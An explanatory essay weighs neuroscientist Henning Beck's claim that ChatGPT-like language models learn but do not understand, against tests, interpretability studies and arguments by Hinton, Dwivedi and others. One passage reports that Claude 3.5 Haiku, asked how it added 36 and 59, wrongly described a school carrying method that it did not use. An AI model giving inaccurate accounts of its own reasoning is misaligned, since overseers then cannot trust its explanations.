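# Henning Beck on whether ChatGPT and other language models understand anything

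## Who Henning Beck is and how a chatbot produces text

Henning Beck is a German author, columnist and speaker who trained as a neuroscientist. He explains brain research to the general public and often argues that people understand things, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) processes patterns. This argument gained a much larger audience after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions, drafts letters and writes computer code. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Philosophers, brain researchers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program understands anything it writes, in part because they disagree about what "understand" means.

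### From the laboratory to the stage

Beck was 29 when he finished his doctorate, if the birth year of 1983 in uklitag's *Henning Beck* is right. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Henning Beck*, he studied biochemistry in Tübingen until 2008 and began a thesis that year at the Hertie Institute for Clinical Brain Research, on a scholarship from the Hertie Foundation. He completed the work at the University of Ulm and took his doctorate in September 2012 at Tübingen's Graduate School of Cellular and Molecular Neuroscience. The school's name suggests that he trained in the biology of nerve cells, a different field from computer modelling of thought.

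Accounts of his next step differ. According to nextMedia.Hamburg's *Henning Beck*, a conference organiser's profile, he "worked at the University of California at Berkeley". London Speaker Bureau says he earned a diploma in project management there in spring 2013 and advised start-ups in Silicon Valley until the end of that year. The second, more specific account is probably the better one, and it suggests that his time at Berkeley belongs more to his business career than to his scientific one.

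By then he was also presenting science to the public. At a science slam, researchers present their own work in about ten minutes to a lay audience, which picks the winner. Beck won a national slam in 2011 and the German championship in 2012. His book *Hirnrissig* ("hare-brained"), published by Hanser in 2014, goes through what its subtitle calls the 20.5 biggest myths about the brain. The blurb in the retailer jpc's listing, *Hirnrissig*, mentions the belief that brain training works like muscle training and the picture of the brain as a perfect calculating machine. His English-language book *Scatterbrain* (2019) goes further, arguing that mistakes and missteps are "the keys to success", according to the summary in UNSW Press' *Henning Beck*. Beck had long treated the brain's untidiness as an advantage over anything that merely calculates, and his later comparison with AI draws on the same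 idea.

DIGITAL X's *Dr. Henning Beck*, a speaker profile from a German technology fair, lists Beck's print column in the business weekly WirtschaftsWoche, his video commentary for the internet portal web.de, and translations of his books into seven languages. He is also a weekly interview guest on Deutschlandfunk Nova, a national public radio channel.

Beck also sells lectures on the brain versus AI. London Speaker Bureau offers one titled "Brain vs. artificial intelligence: Who's holding the upper hand?" Another agency, Premium Speakers, says in its advertising that the brain will keep the upper hand "for the foreseeable future". It also promises an explanation of why "deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers, the method behind language models) falls short and "deep understanding" makes the difference. nextMedia.Hamburg had him on the programme of a conference for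 media managers on 12 November 2026, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Henning Beck über KI*, reports that he opened the Digital Days in Vienna on 18 November with a keynote called "Gehirn vs. KI" (brain versus AI).

A speaker who is paid to talk about the brain's superiority has a financial reason to keep arguing for it. That doesn't make Beck's arguments wrong, and companies that sell chatbots have the opposite interest. The agencies' slogans may also not be his own words. His expertise matters more in weighing his case. Beck speaks as a communicator of brain research. He does not develop language models, and none of these profiles mentions any research by him on them. Premium Speakers says he is still active in research projects but names none. Nerve cells and memory fall within his field, but he is an informed outsider on what happens inside ChatGPT, so his claims about it need support from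 people who have studied it.

His interview in TÜV NORD's *The brain* appeared on 8 September 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so anything he said in it about computers concerned the machines of that time. Munich Re's *The brain works with 20 watts*, another long interview on brains and AI, is undated, so readers can't safely take it as a comment on chatbots.

### How a language model writes

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. A common word such as "cat" is usually one token, while a long German compound may break into four or five. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each token has a number.

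The tokens then go into a neural network, a very large chain of arithmetic operations. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In every layer, the numbers for one token take up information from the tokens before it, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". At the end the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

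p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting the chatbot's operator can choose. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

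Suppose a user asks for a short story about a cat, and the answer so far reads "The cat slept on the". The following probabilities are invented, and for simplicity only four continuations are possible.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 50% | 68% | 38% |
| floor | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| roof | 15% | 6% | 21% |
| piano | 5% | 1% | 12% |

At temperature 1, the draw works like a wheel of fortune on which "sofa" takes up half the rim and "piano" a twentieth. Most spins land on "sofa" or "floor". Now and then one lands on "roof", and the next calculation then starts from "The cat slept on the roof", which makes words such as "tiles" or "rain" more probable than they would have been after "sofa". One unlikely draw early on can therefore make two answers to the same question quite different.

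Two users' independent draws at this point produce the same word with a probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. Their stories therefore differ at this single token in nearly two cases out of three, and an answer of ordinary length contains hundreds of tokens.

Varying answers to the same question therefore do not show that the model has a mind or has changed it. Januschewsky, a consultant who advises small firms on AI, gives the same explanation in a one-line definition of sampling, the technical name for the draw, and adds that varying answers are a nuisance developers want to remove, not an essential trait of the technology. The formula largely supports this. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, as the table shows, and at zero the program always takes that token, although small rounding differences on the servers can still tip a near tie.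 Repeatable answers can still be wrong. A model that gives the highest probability to a wrong date will produce that date every time at temperature zero.

The spread of the probabilities also explains why some questions get more consistent answers than others. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris", so the random draw almost always produces that word. After a question about the birth year of a little-known painter, the probability may be split about equally among three years. Three users may then get three different answers, each stated just as fluently and confidently.

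### Where the probabilities come from

Beckstein's university handout *Was ist und wie funktioniert ChatGPT?* describes machine learning as programming by adjustment. Developers choose a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and let a mathematical optimisation procedure set them so that as many inputs as possible lead to a suitable output. No programmer has to write down that cats prefer sofas to pianos.

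A language model is trained on stretches of existing text, and the correct output for each is the token that actually came next. In the cat example, if the real text continues with "sofa", to which the model gave 50 per cent, the penalty is −ln(0.5), or about 0.7. For "piano", at 5 per cent, it would be about 3.0. The training procedure then shifts all the parameters very slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch. Over trillions of tokens, the model's probabilities come to reflect grammar, common facts, styles of argument and many other patterns that help predict text. After training, the parameters ordinarily stay fixed, so a conversation with a user supplies new text to calculate with but does not change them.

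A model at this stage continues text well but makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further. They have people or other models judge its answers, then adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. They also train it on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, often with long intermediate reasoning, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Developers also teach the model to use tools. It writes a search query or a calculation in an agreed format, other software carries it out and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

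After this training, the word "predict" fits less well, because the probabilities no longer estimate how a web page would continue. They are higher for the kinds of continuation that earned good marks or solved the problem. The chatbot still produces one token after another, and to that extent the common remark that it "only predicts words" is true.

The remark describes the output and leaves open how the network computes it. Given the text "3,481 times 27 is", a model might assign a high probability to the digits of 93,987 because that line occurred in its training text, or because training produced a procedure in its layers that multiplies. The output would be the same in either case. A person also types one letter at a time, and nobody can tell from the keystrokes alone whether that person is copying or composing. To find out what the model is doing, researchers have to give it multiplication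 problems that cannot have been in its training text, or examine the network while it calculates. The mechanism by itself neither shows that a language model understands nor rules it out.

### Two meanings of "understand"

Suppose a dentist has never had a toothache. She can explain why cold water hurts a damaged tooth, infer from a patient's wince which tooth is the likely cause, choose a treatment, and apply what she knows to a case her textbooks didn't cover. Most patients would say she understands toothache very well, though one kept awake by a throbbing jaw might say she has no idea.

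Both are right, because they mean different things. The dentist has functional understanding, which is the ability to explain, infer, apply and transfer an idea, whatever goes on inside. She partly lacks experiential understanding, which means grasping something consciously, or through a body and a life in the world. She has had other pains and can imagine this one from them. A language model has no body, and whether it has any experience at all is far more contested.

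In much of the quarrel over chatbots, the two sides mean different things by "understanding" without noticing it. Someone who says that ChatGPT cannot understand the word "coffee" because it has never drunk any is denying it experiential understanding. Someone who answers that it can diagnose a fault in an espresso machine is crediting it with functional understanding, which does not contradict the first claim. The two sides conflict only when one goes further, for instance by arguing that a system without experience must also fail at explaining or at applying what it has learned to new cases. The distinction matters for Beck's contrast between learning and understanding, because an argument that is strong for one meaning of "understanding" can be weak for the other.

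Functional understanding shows in performance, so researchers can test it by setting new problems and counting the failures, though they have to make sure the answers were not in the training text. There is no agreed test for experiential understanding. Asking the chatbot does not help much, because it learned to write about pain and coffee from people who had felt pain and drunk coffee, and it would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it experienced anything.

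## Why Beck says machines learn but do not understand

In the TÜV NORD interview of September 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Beck said, "Computers can learn, but they can't understand." Much of what he has argued about machines since then is a variation on this claim. By learning, he meant adjusting to large collections of examples, as deep-learning programs did at the time. Understanding, for him, also includes knowing what a thing is for and how it fits into the rest of the world.

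### Smoke detectors, chairs and chess

Beck's favourite example is how a small child learns. He recalled being in a hallway with a two-year-old neighbour who said, "Oh, a smoke detector." Beck doubted that the boy's parents had first shown him 100,000 of them. A computer, he complained, needed tens of thousands of pictures to recognise a cat with 70 per cent probability. Psychologists call what the boy did fast mapping, which means learning what a new word or object is from one or very few encounters. Beck admitted that nobody knew how the brain does this.

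Beck's figures made the machines look worse than they were. In 2015 a Microsoft program had the right label among its five best guesses for more than 96 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, the standard test at the time. But it had trained on roughly a thousand labelled photographs of each kind of object, and a toddler needs far fewer examples to recognise a smoke detector, so Beck's main point still holds. The comparison does exaggerate the child's advantage a little, because a two-year-old has been awake for something like 8,000 hours and has spent many of them looking at lamps, ceilings and round white things, which helps him recognise his first smoke detector. Beck also couldn't know how often the parents had pointed one out.

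Beck also said that no computer can understand that a chair is more than a seat with four legs and a backrest, that cats are living beings, or that time can't run backwards. A program trained on labelled photographs could tell chairs from tables, but it could not work out that a tree stump will do as a seat, that a doll's-house chair won't, or that a person can stand on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb. He said such programs find correlations, which are not enough to understand the world.

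In the undated Munich Re interview, Beck made the same point using newly coined words. People can use "Brexit" or "Teuro" (a German joke word combining *teuer*, "expensive", with "euro") after hearing it once, because they understand the idea behind it. Someone who first hears "Teuro" in a complaint about restaurant prices can then apply it to haircuts. "Current computer systems cannot do this," Beck said, though "current" may well refer to systems older than ChatGPT.

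His other example there was chess. A program may play very well, he said, without knowing what a pawn or a king is, or that chess is a game. In his account, it applies rules and gives the best answer because somebody has told it beforehand what that answer is. The last part is wrong for some programs. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules and found its good moves by playing against itself. Beck's point still holds for AlphaZero, since nothing in the program connected the board with monarchs or rivalry.

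A language model's training text is full of such connections. A chatbot can explain that chess is a board game for two, that chairs are for sitting on and that cats are alive. Beck's chess and chair examples concerned older programs and do not apply to ChatGPT as they stand. To use them against a chatbot, he would have to argue that it can describe chess correctly without knowing what chess is.

Beck was still using the toddler comparison in 2026. *Gehirn vs. Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Digital X's announcement of his 25-minute lecture on 11 March 2026, says the lecture will explain "why a toddler beats every deep learning algorithm". "Every" would include the language models of 2026, but the announcement gives no argument for the claim, and the wording may be the organiser's.

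### What he has said about ChatGPT

Beck's clearest remarks on ChatGPT itself come from *Natürliche vs. künstliche Intelligenz*, an interview with CAS, a German company that sells software for managing customer relations and had booked him as a speaker. The interview is also undated, but it must be later than ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and CAS recommends his 2023 book on the "12 laws of stupidity" at the end.

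Beck says there that people think from the end, while AI does the opposite. Before people speak, they already have the idea and the end of the sentence in mind, and they then find words to fit the thought. ChatGPT builds a sentence step by step, calculating which word is statistically most plausible after a given word. (It actually uses all the preceding text, but Beck's error doesn't affect his contrast.) Beck stresses that people do not work this way. In CAS's own English version, *Natural vs. artificial intelligence*, this became "Humans, however, don't do that right now", which makes the difference sound temporary.

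Many people begin a sentence without knowing how it will end. Beck's claim is stronger if it concerns the thought rather than the wording, because a speaker normally has something to say before choosing words for it. Whether a language model does anything comparable, such as settling on a later word before it writes the earlier ones, depends on what happens inside the network.

Beck argues that machines lack intention as well as thought. He says there is no scientific support for the idea that an intention arises merely because a system processes information in a statistically optimised way. He calls this idea a mere belief, a "technology religion", and concludes that it is far-fetched to expect current AI ever to act independently.

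Beck also returns to correlation, with a better example. Migratory birds fly south every year, but that does not cause winter. He thinks people can tell causes from correlations because they constantly build causal models of the world. He says they understand that the sun warms the earth by simulating in their minds what it would be like to be the sun. The claim about simulation is doubtful as a general account, since a physicist can calculate how radiation heats a planet without imagining being a star, but the claim that people build causal models does not depend on it.

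Beck comes closest to a claim about missing meaning when he says that the really important things in our lives have never ended up on the internet, and that people have never written them down or said them aloud. If he is right, a program trained on text lacks part of what makes the text meaningful to human readers. In the same interview, he says the great weakness of human thinking is that people personify everything around them. He does not apply this to chatbots, but it would help explain why so many users feel that ChatGPT understands them.

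Later reports add little. London Speaker Bureau's *Exclusive Interview with Henning Beck*, also undated but later than the 2023 book, paraphrases him as saying that AI "still lacks" an understanding of context and nuance. According to Januschewsky's summary of the interview Beck gave before his Vienna keynote of November 2026, he spoke mainly about users, saying that uncritical use of AI makes people easy to manipulate, while critical use helps them understand.

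Beck does not rule out that a machine could one day understand, although some of his remarks suggest otherwise, such as his 2016 comment that computers were as dumb as they had been a hundred years earlier. In the same interview, he said that anyone who worked out the brain's shortcuts could use them to improve artificial intelligence. He told Munich Re that a machine more intelligent than a human being is conceivable in theory, and that today's technology only recognizes patterns. To CAS he spoke of "current" AI technology. He believes that more speed and more data will not produce understanding, but that a different method might.

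### The argument in four premises

Beck argues through examples. Assembled from the three interviews, his case runs roughly like this:

1. A language model, like other deep-learning programs, extracts correlations from its training data. (Empirical.)
2. To understand something is to have a concept of it that carries over from familiar cases to new ones. (A definition.)
3. Correlations, however many, do not supply such concepts. (Empirical.)
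4. The system wants nothing, and so it means nothing by what it writes. (Part empirical, part definition.)

Therefore the system learns but does not understand.

The definition in the second premise is close to Beck's own words. He told Munich Re that people understand what information relates to and abstract from it, so they can relate it to other things. This is functional understanding, the dentist's kind. If understanding is the ability to carry an idea over to new cases, then a program that reliably does so understands, whatever it is made of, a conclusion Beck may not have wanted. He could avoid it by adding that understanding must involve experience, but then the toddler and the smoke detector would no longer support his argument, because they are examples of performance.

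Hardly anyone disputes that the first premise describes training accurately, but the multiplication example showed that it is much less certain as a description of the finished network. Beck gives no argument for moving from how the system learned to what it has learned.

The third premise carries most of the weight, and the migratory birds are his best support for it. Suppose a program has nothing but a century of records of bird departures and temperatures. It will find that cold weather almost always follows the departure of the birds:

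P(winter soon | the birds have left) ≈ 1

Now suppose somebody drives all the birds away in June. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks an event that someone has brought about from outside:

P(winter soon | do(the birds leave)) ≈ 0

The two quantities are different, and the records contain only the first. The records fit either the theory that departing birds bring on the winter or the theory that shortening days cause both the departures and the winter. More records of the same kind will not show which theory is right. For that, a researcher needs an experiment or some prior knowledge of how birds and seasons work.

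Beck is right that statistical analysis alone does not reveal causes if the data are bare observations. But text also includes reports of experiments and other people's explanations, such as the explanation that day length prompts many birds to migrate. A reader who has never seen a swallow can learn this from an encyclopaedia. A language model trained on that encyclopaedia may have learned the causal relation or only how to repeat the sentence, and only tests on new cases would show which.

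The fourth premise is independent of the other three, and its second half is a respectable view in the philosophy of language. Paul Grice, a British philosopher, argued in 1957 that speakers mean something by an utterance when they intend it to affect a listener, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. On this view, an automatic loudspeaker that announces a late train means nothing by it. The passengers still learn that the train is late, because the words have a meaning in the language whether or not anyone means something by them. If a chatbot is like the loudspeaker, nobody is telling the user anything, but the chatbot could still be able to explain, infer or apply an idea.

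The first half, that the system wants nothing, depends on what counts as wanting. In 2016 Beck said he would not worry until a computer started playing the video game World of Warcraft of its own accord because it was more fun than chess. This suggests that his standard is a goal the system has chosen for itself. By a looser standard, a chess program already has the goal of winning, and a chatbot that searches the web and corrects its own code has the goal of completing its task. Beck would answer that a person set those goals. But employees also work toward goals that others have set, and nobody concludes that they intend nothing. Employees do have their own reasons for taking the job, though.

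Beck's support for this half is also thin. He concludes that independent action by current AI is far-fetched because there is no evidence that statistics can give rise to intentions. That lack of evidence is a fair reply to anyone who says that ChatGPT has intentions, but it does not show that such systems cannot acquire them. The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg gives a reason that does not rest on missing evidence. According to the introduction to hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen*, an interview of 29 September 2026, he holds that machines cannot develop real autonomy unless they are anchored in a physical and social environment. Engineers could try to meet that condition.

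### Two brain researchers who argue a similar view

Gabriele Lohmann works on brain imaging in Tübingen, where Beck took his doctorate, and unlike him she uses and adapts AI models in her research. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics used her verdict as the title of an interview of 13 May 2026, *AI doesn't really have a clue what it's doing* (2026). Lohmann describes giving ChatGPT a manuscript and asking how important the work is and what to do next. She calls the suggestions "surprisingly good", but on a closer look she finds that the models recognize patterns and calculate which word is likely to come next, with no real understanding.

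This is Beck's first premise and his conclusion, without the steps between them. Lohmann gives no example of a suggestion that failed on closer inspection, but she does propose a test. AI systems master existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in about two years, so she is building a new one on logical thinking, which she expects them to take quite a while to master. She treats understanding at least partly as something a system shows by solving problems. She also seems to expect that some AI will eventually pass, but she does not say whether that would change her mind.

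One of her own projects bears on Beck's complaint that machines need masses of pictures. A doctoral student of hers wanted a program to mark out brain regions in images from an unusually powerful scanner, but the institute had such scans from only about 100 people. The student adapted a model already trained on thousands of images from ordinary scanners, and it worked well. The program still needed far more examples than the toddler, who learned from one smoke detector. But its earlier training greatly reduced the number of new examples it needed, which makes the case more like the toddler's than Beck's account of deep learning would suggest.

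Veena Dwivedi, a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Brock University in Canada, emphasizes meaning. In a June 2025 article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, she responds to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who says language models really do understand what they are saying. Since the 1990s, Dwivedi has studied how people process language, partly by measuring their brainwaves as they read or listen.

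Dwivedi's first objection is that text is not language. Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, yet their speakers can converse, and linguists count the spoken forms as one language. People mostly talk face to face in a shared setting, where tone of voice, eye contact and facial expression help convey meaning. Even babies pick up such cues. Her example is the sentence "I'm pregnant", which listeners understand differently depending on who says it and in what situation. If Dwivedi said it at her age, she writes, her husband would be shocked and disbelieving. A teenager might say it to her boyfriend about an unplanned pregnancy, or a wife to her husband after years of fertility treatment.

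The example fills a gap in Beck's remarks by showing how much of an ordinary sentence's meaning can lie outside its words. It is less damaging to chatbots than it looks, because Dwivedi describes all three situations in writing, and a chatbot given the same descriptions could be asked to explain how the three messages differ. If it succeeded, its handicap would be that users seldom type out the whole setting, and a colleague reading an email from a stranger has the same handicap.

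Her second objection is harder to answer by adding text. Dwivedi reports from her own research that a person's emotional state can alter their brainwave patterns as they process the meaning of a sentence, and she holds that human thought always takes place in an emotional context. She concludes that computer code responding to text does not come close to what people's brains do when they understand. This is persuasive as a claim about experiential understanding, since the husband who has waited years for the news does more than classify it as good. But Dwivedi defines understanding by the human kind, so a system without feelings fails however well it explains, infers or applies what it has read. Hinton could accept her brainwave findings and still disagree with her about what "understanding" means.

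## The case that language models do understand, and what the tests show

Geoffrey Hinton agrees with Beck that a language model learns by predicting text, but concludes that it does understand. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded on 6 December 2024, he complained that some scientists still talk of a statistical trick "despite all the evidence that they do understand what they're saying".

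### Why prediction might require understanding

In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated interview from after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, he argues that only a system that understands what was said can predict the next word really well. A program could predict moderately well by looking up "fish and" in a table of common phrases and finding "chips". Hinton says that people who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots" have such a table in mind. But the table is useless when the text is new. If the text is a question and the next word begins the answer, a program that has not understood the question will predict badly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same case in 2023 with the example of a detective novel. A reader has to have followed the plot to predict the name of the culprit when the detective reveals it on the last page.

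The argument shows that understanding would lower the penalty in training, so training pushes towards it. It does not show how far training gets, or rule out that a huge collection of cruder tricks could do nearly as well. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raises another doubt. Its author admits to spending much of the time in research meetings on autocomplete, like a well-trained chatbot. If an expert can respond to a colleague's problem almost automatically, a sensible reply is weak evidence of thought at that moment. But the expert did have to understand the subject earlier, which slightly supports Hinton's view.

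*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), a survey of the dispute by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, cites a 2022 poll of 480 specialists in language processing. They were almost evenly split, with 51 per cent agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some nontrivial sense", given enough data and computing power. The question was about what is possible in principle, not about any existing chatbot.

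Some researchers think meaning comes from conceptual role, that is, from how an idea relates to other ideas. The word "Tuesday", for example, doesn't refer to anything people can touch. They understand it because they know that Tuesday follows Monday and that most shops are open that day, and a program could learn such relations from text. Opponents prefer the word "tickle", which a speaker has to connect with a sensation and not just with more words. Both are good examples, "Tuesday" of functional understanding and "tickle" of experiential understanding.

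Mitchell and Krakauer's position in 2023 was close to Beck's. They held that people understand through concepts, which they described as internal models of categories, situations, events and oneself, including knowledge of causes. Such models let people generalise, draw analogies and work out what would have happened in other circumstances. They wrote that AI systems at the time showed only "limited sparks" of these abilities. But they allowed that correlations on an enormous scale might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding, a possibility Beck does not discuss.

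### New words from one encounter

Beck's example of "Brexit", a new word that people can use after hearing it once, can be tested on a language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports a very similar test, in which OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to use invented words. The idea came from research on children. In 1978 the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett found that small children could learn something of the meaning of an unfamiliar colour word, "chromium", from very few encounters. Their work began the study of this quick word learning, known as fast mapping.

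The researchers first showed GPT-3 an invented word, its definition and a sentence they had written with it. Then they gave the model another word and definition and asked it to write the sentence. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about receiving one from an uncle and loving to play it at home. The definition did not mention playing, so the model had drawn on what it had learned about other instruments. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes" and added that the fighters then went out for ice cream. The past tense is oddly spelled and the "at" is awkward, but the sentence makes sense as a description of a toy sword fight.

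In this small demonstration, GPT-3 wrote five sentences and its own developers judged them, though they did not discard any failed attempts. The model was given a definition each time, while someone who hears "Teuro" in a complaint about restaurant prices has to guess the meaning. Chatbots can now do this harder task too, as readers can check by making up a word.

Model size affected the results. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) describes the same test on two much smaller models. One of them, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, repeated the definition of one word, copied the example sentence for another and used "screeg" in a sentence that did not fit. Even large models do not react to new words exactly as people do. In the experiments behind *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), people chose between made-up words without definitions. They split evenly on some pairs,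 but about 95 per cent agreed on the clearest one, apparently because of the words' form alone. Language models showed little sensitivity to form.

GPT-3 used "Gigamuru" through in-context learning, in which a trained model uses something new in its prompt without any change to its stored parameters. The word is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it and puts it into a later prompt, whereas the boy who has learned "smoke detector" still knows it the next day. The comparison also has to include the training that made in-context learning possible, which differs enormously from a child's learning.

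BabyLM, a yearly research competition, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. That is roughly what a child has taken in by the age of 12, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025). The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens and then on about 5 trillion more, as its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes. The ratio is:

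35,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 350,000

Four English tokens make roughly three words, so by word count the model still received about 260,000 times as much text as the twelve-year-old. In the first few years of life, a child hears perhaps 10 million words, so the ratio for a young child is ten times larger.

Models trained on an amount of text closer to what a child hears do much worse. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard and said at home. One model, trained on all 2.8 million tokens from 20 families, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Another test used made-up names. A model that learns that a "wug" is a kind of dog, for instance, should attribute a dog's properties to a wug. The same model scored 50.5 per cent on this test, no better than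 guessing. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since 2.8 million tokens is less than most children hear and a transcript leaves out everything the child saw.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also notes that in-context learning is difficult to produce in models of BabyLM size. None of the earlier entries trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models, so adding pictures has not been an easy remedy. Hinton, too, thinks the brain may learn differently. He told Mounk that a person lives for about two billion seconds and has some 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, whereas the largest models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples.

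Beck is therefore wrong that language models cannot learn a new concept, in the functional sense, from one encounter. He is right that they first need far more experience than a child does, and the gap is much wider for text than the one he described for pictures of cats. A model also cannot learn from a definition what a Gigamuru sounds like, so his claim still stands for experiential understanding.

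### Correlations or concepts

Some good evidence from older systems supports Beck's premise that correlations do not supply concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a language model called BERT had to decide which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its negation. BERT did nearly as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" were clues to the right answer, and when they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT's score fell to about chance.

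In 2023, the cognitive scientists Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones described a test similar to Beck's chair example, in which GPT-3 judged unusual uses of objects. A camper who has forgotten her pillow can use a sweater stuffed with leaves but not one filled with water, and people see this at once even if they have never read about either. GPT-3's judgements only partly matched people's, and Glenberg and Jones attributed the differences to its lack of a body.

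Later models have caught up on many questions of this kind. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday problems about space, time and social life. At first, ordinary people beat every model on it, with nine people averaging 83.7 per cent. Its makers have since crossed out a sentence saying that people outperformed every tested model, the best of which had scored 81.9. Nine people are a small sample, but a body no longer seems necessary for answering most questions about the physical world that people can put into words.

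Scores cannot rule out shortcuts that nobody has noticed, so researchers also look inside the network. The American company Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model it released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable copy of parts of the network. The copy breaks the network's activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. Such a feature is an internal representation, a pattern of activity that stands for something the text is about. The researchers traced which features led to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

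One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The tracing showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced. The researchers had changed a suspected cause and watched the effect, a kind of experiment that Beck's bird records lack. The model also had a memorised shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", which ran alongside the two-step route through Texas.

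The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. The features for the last digit were also active in other settings, such as a table of astronomical measurements where the next number depended on the same addition. This meets Beck's own criterion of transfer to new cases. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it incorrectly said that it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

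These experiments are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what happens inside the model. Anthropic also sells the model it studied. The experiments still refute the general claim that a system trained to predict text can contain only links between words.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study dated 24 November, bears on how reliably current models use what they have learned. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built from one original question. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five models from earlier in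 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a wrong answer would look absurd to an ordinary person.

| Score of the five best models | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| At least one success in four within a family | 100% |
| Consistently correct across repeats and variants | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest for consistency. Weaker models scored much lower, one of them 18.6 per cent.

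The drop is less dramatic than it looks. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The best models come close to that and succeeded at least once in every family, so most of their failures look like lapses rather than missing concepts. The exam also provides little evidence about Beck's main concern, since only 8 of the 544 questions test cause and effect and another 16 test common sense about the physical world.

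The models' main weakness is pictures, which account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of vision, found counting accuracy between 4.6 and 27.5 per cent, even as the models' overall scores rose. These failures concern grounding, the connection of words to perception, action and things in the world. A chatbot can explain what counting is and then miscount the mugs in a picture. Beck would expect this sort of failure from a system that learned mostly from text.

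Beck's premise is therefore false as a general rule, because training on correlations can produce internal representations that work like concepts. In the functional sense, current models understand much of what they write, though less reliably than their best answers suggest, and much less well on visual tasks. None of this is evidence for or against experiential understanding. A feature for Texas helps the model reach the answer "Austin", but nobody has shown that the model experiences anything when that feature is active.

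### Goals, plans and wants

Beck also says that AI has no intentions. "Intention" can mean pursuing a goal over many steps, planning ahead, or wanting something for its own sake, and the evidence differs for each.

Current systems do pursue goals that people give them. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. When asked to repair a program, it reads the code, makes a change and runs the tests, and if they fail, it reads the error message and tries something else. Agents working this way produced the long computer-checked proofs of 2026. A thermostat also has a goal, in a limited sense, but only one way of reaching it, whereas an agent can drop a method that fails and look for another. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2020 that useful language systems might be better described as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions.

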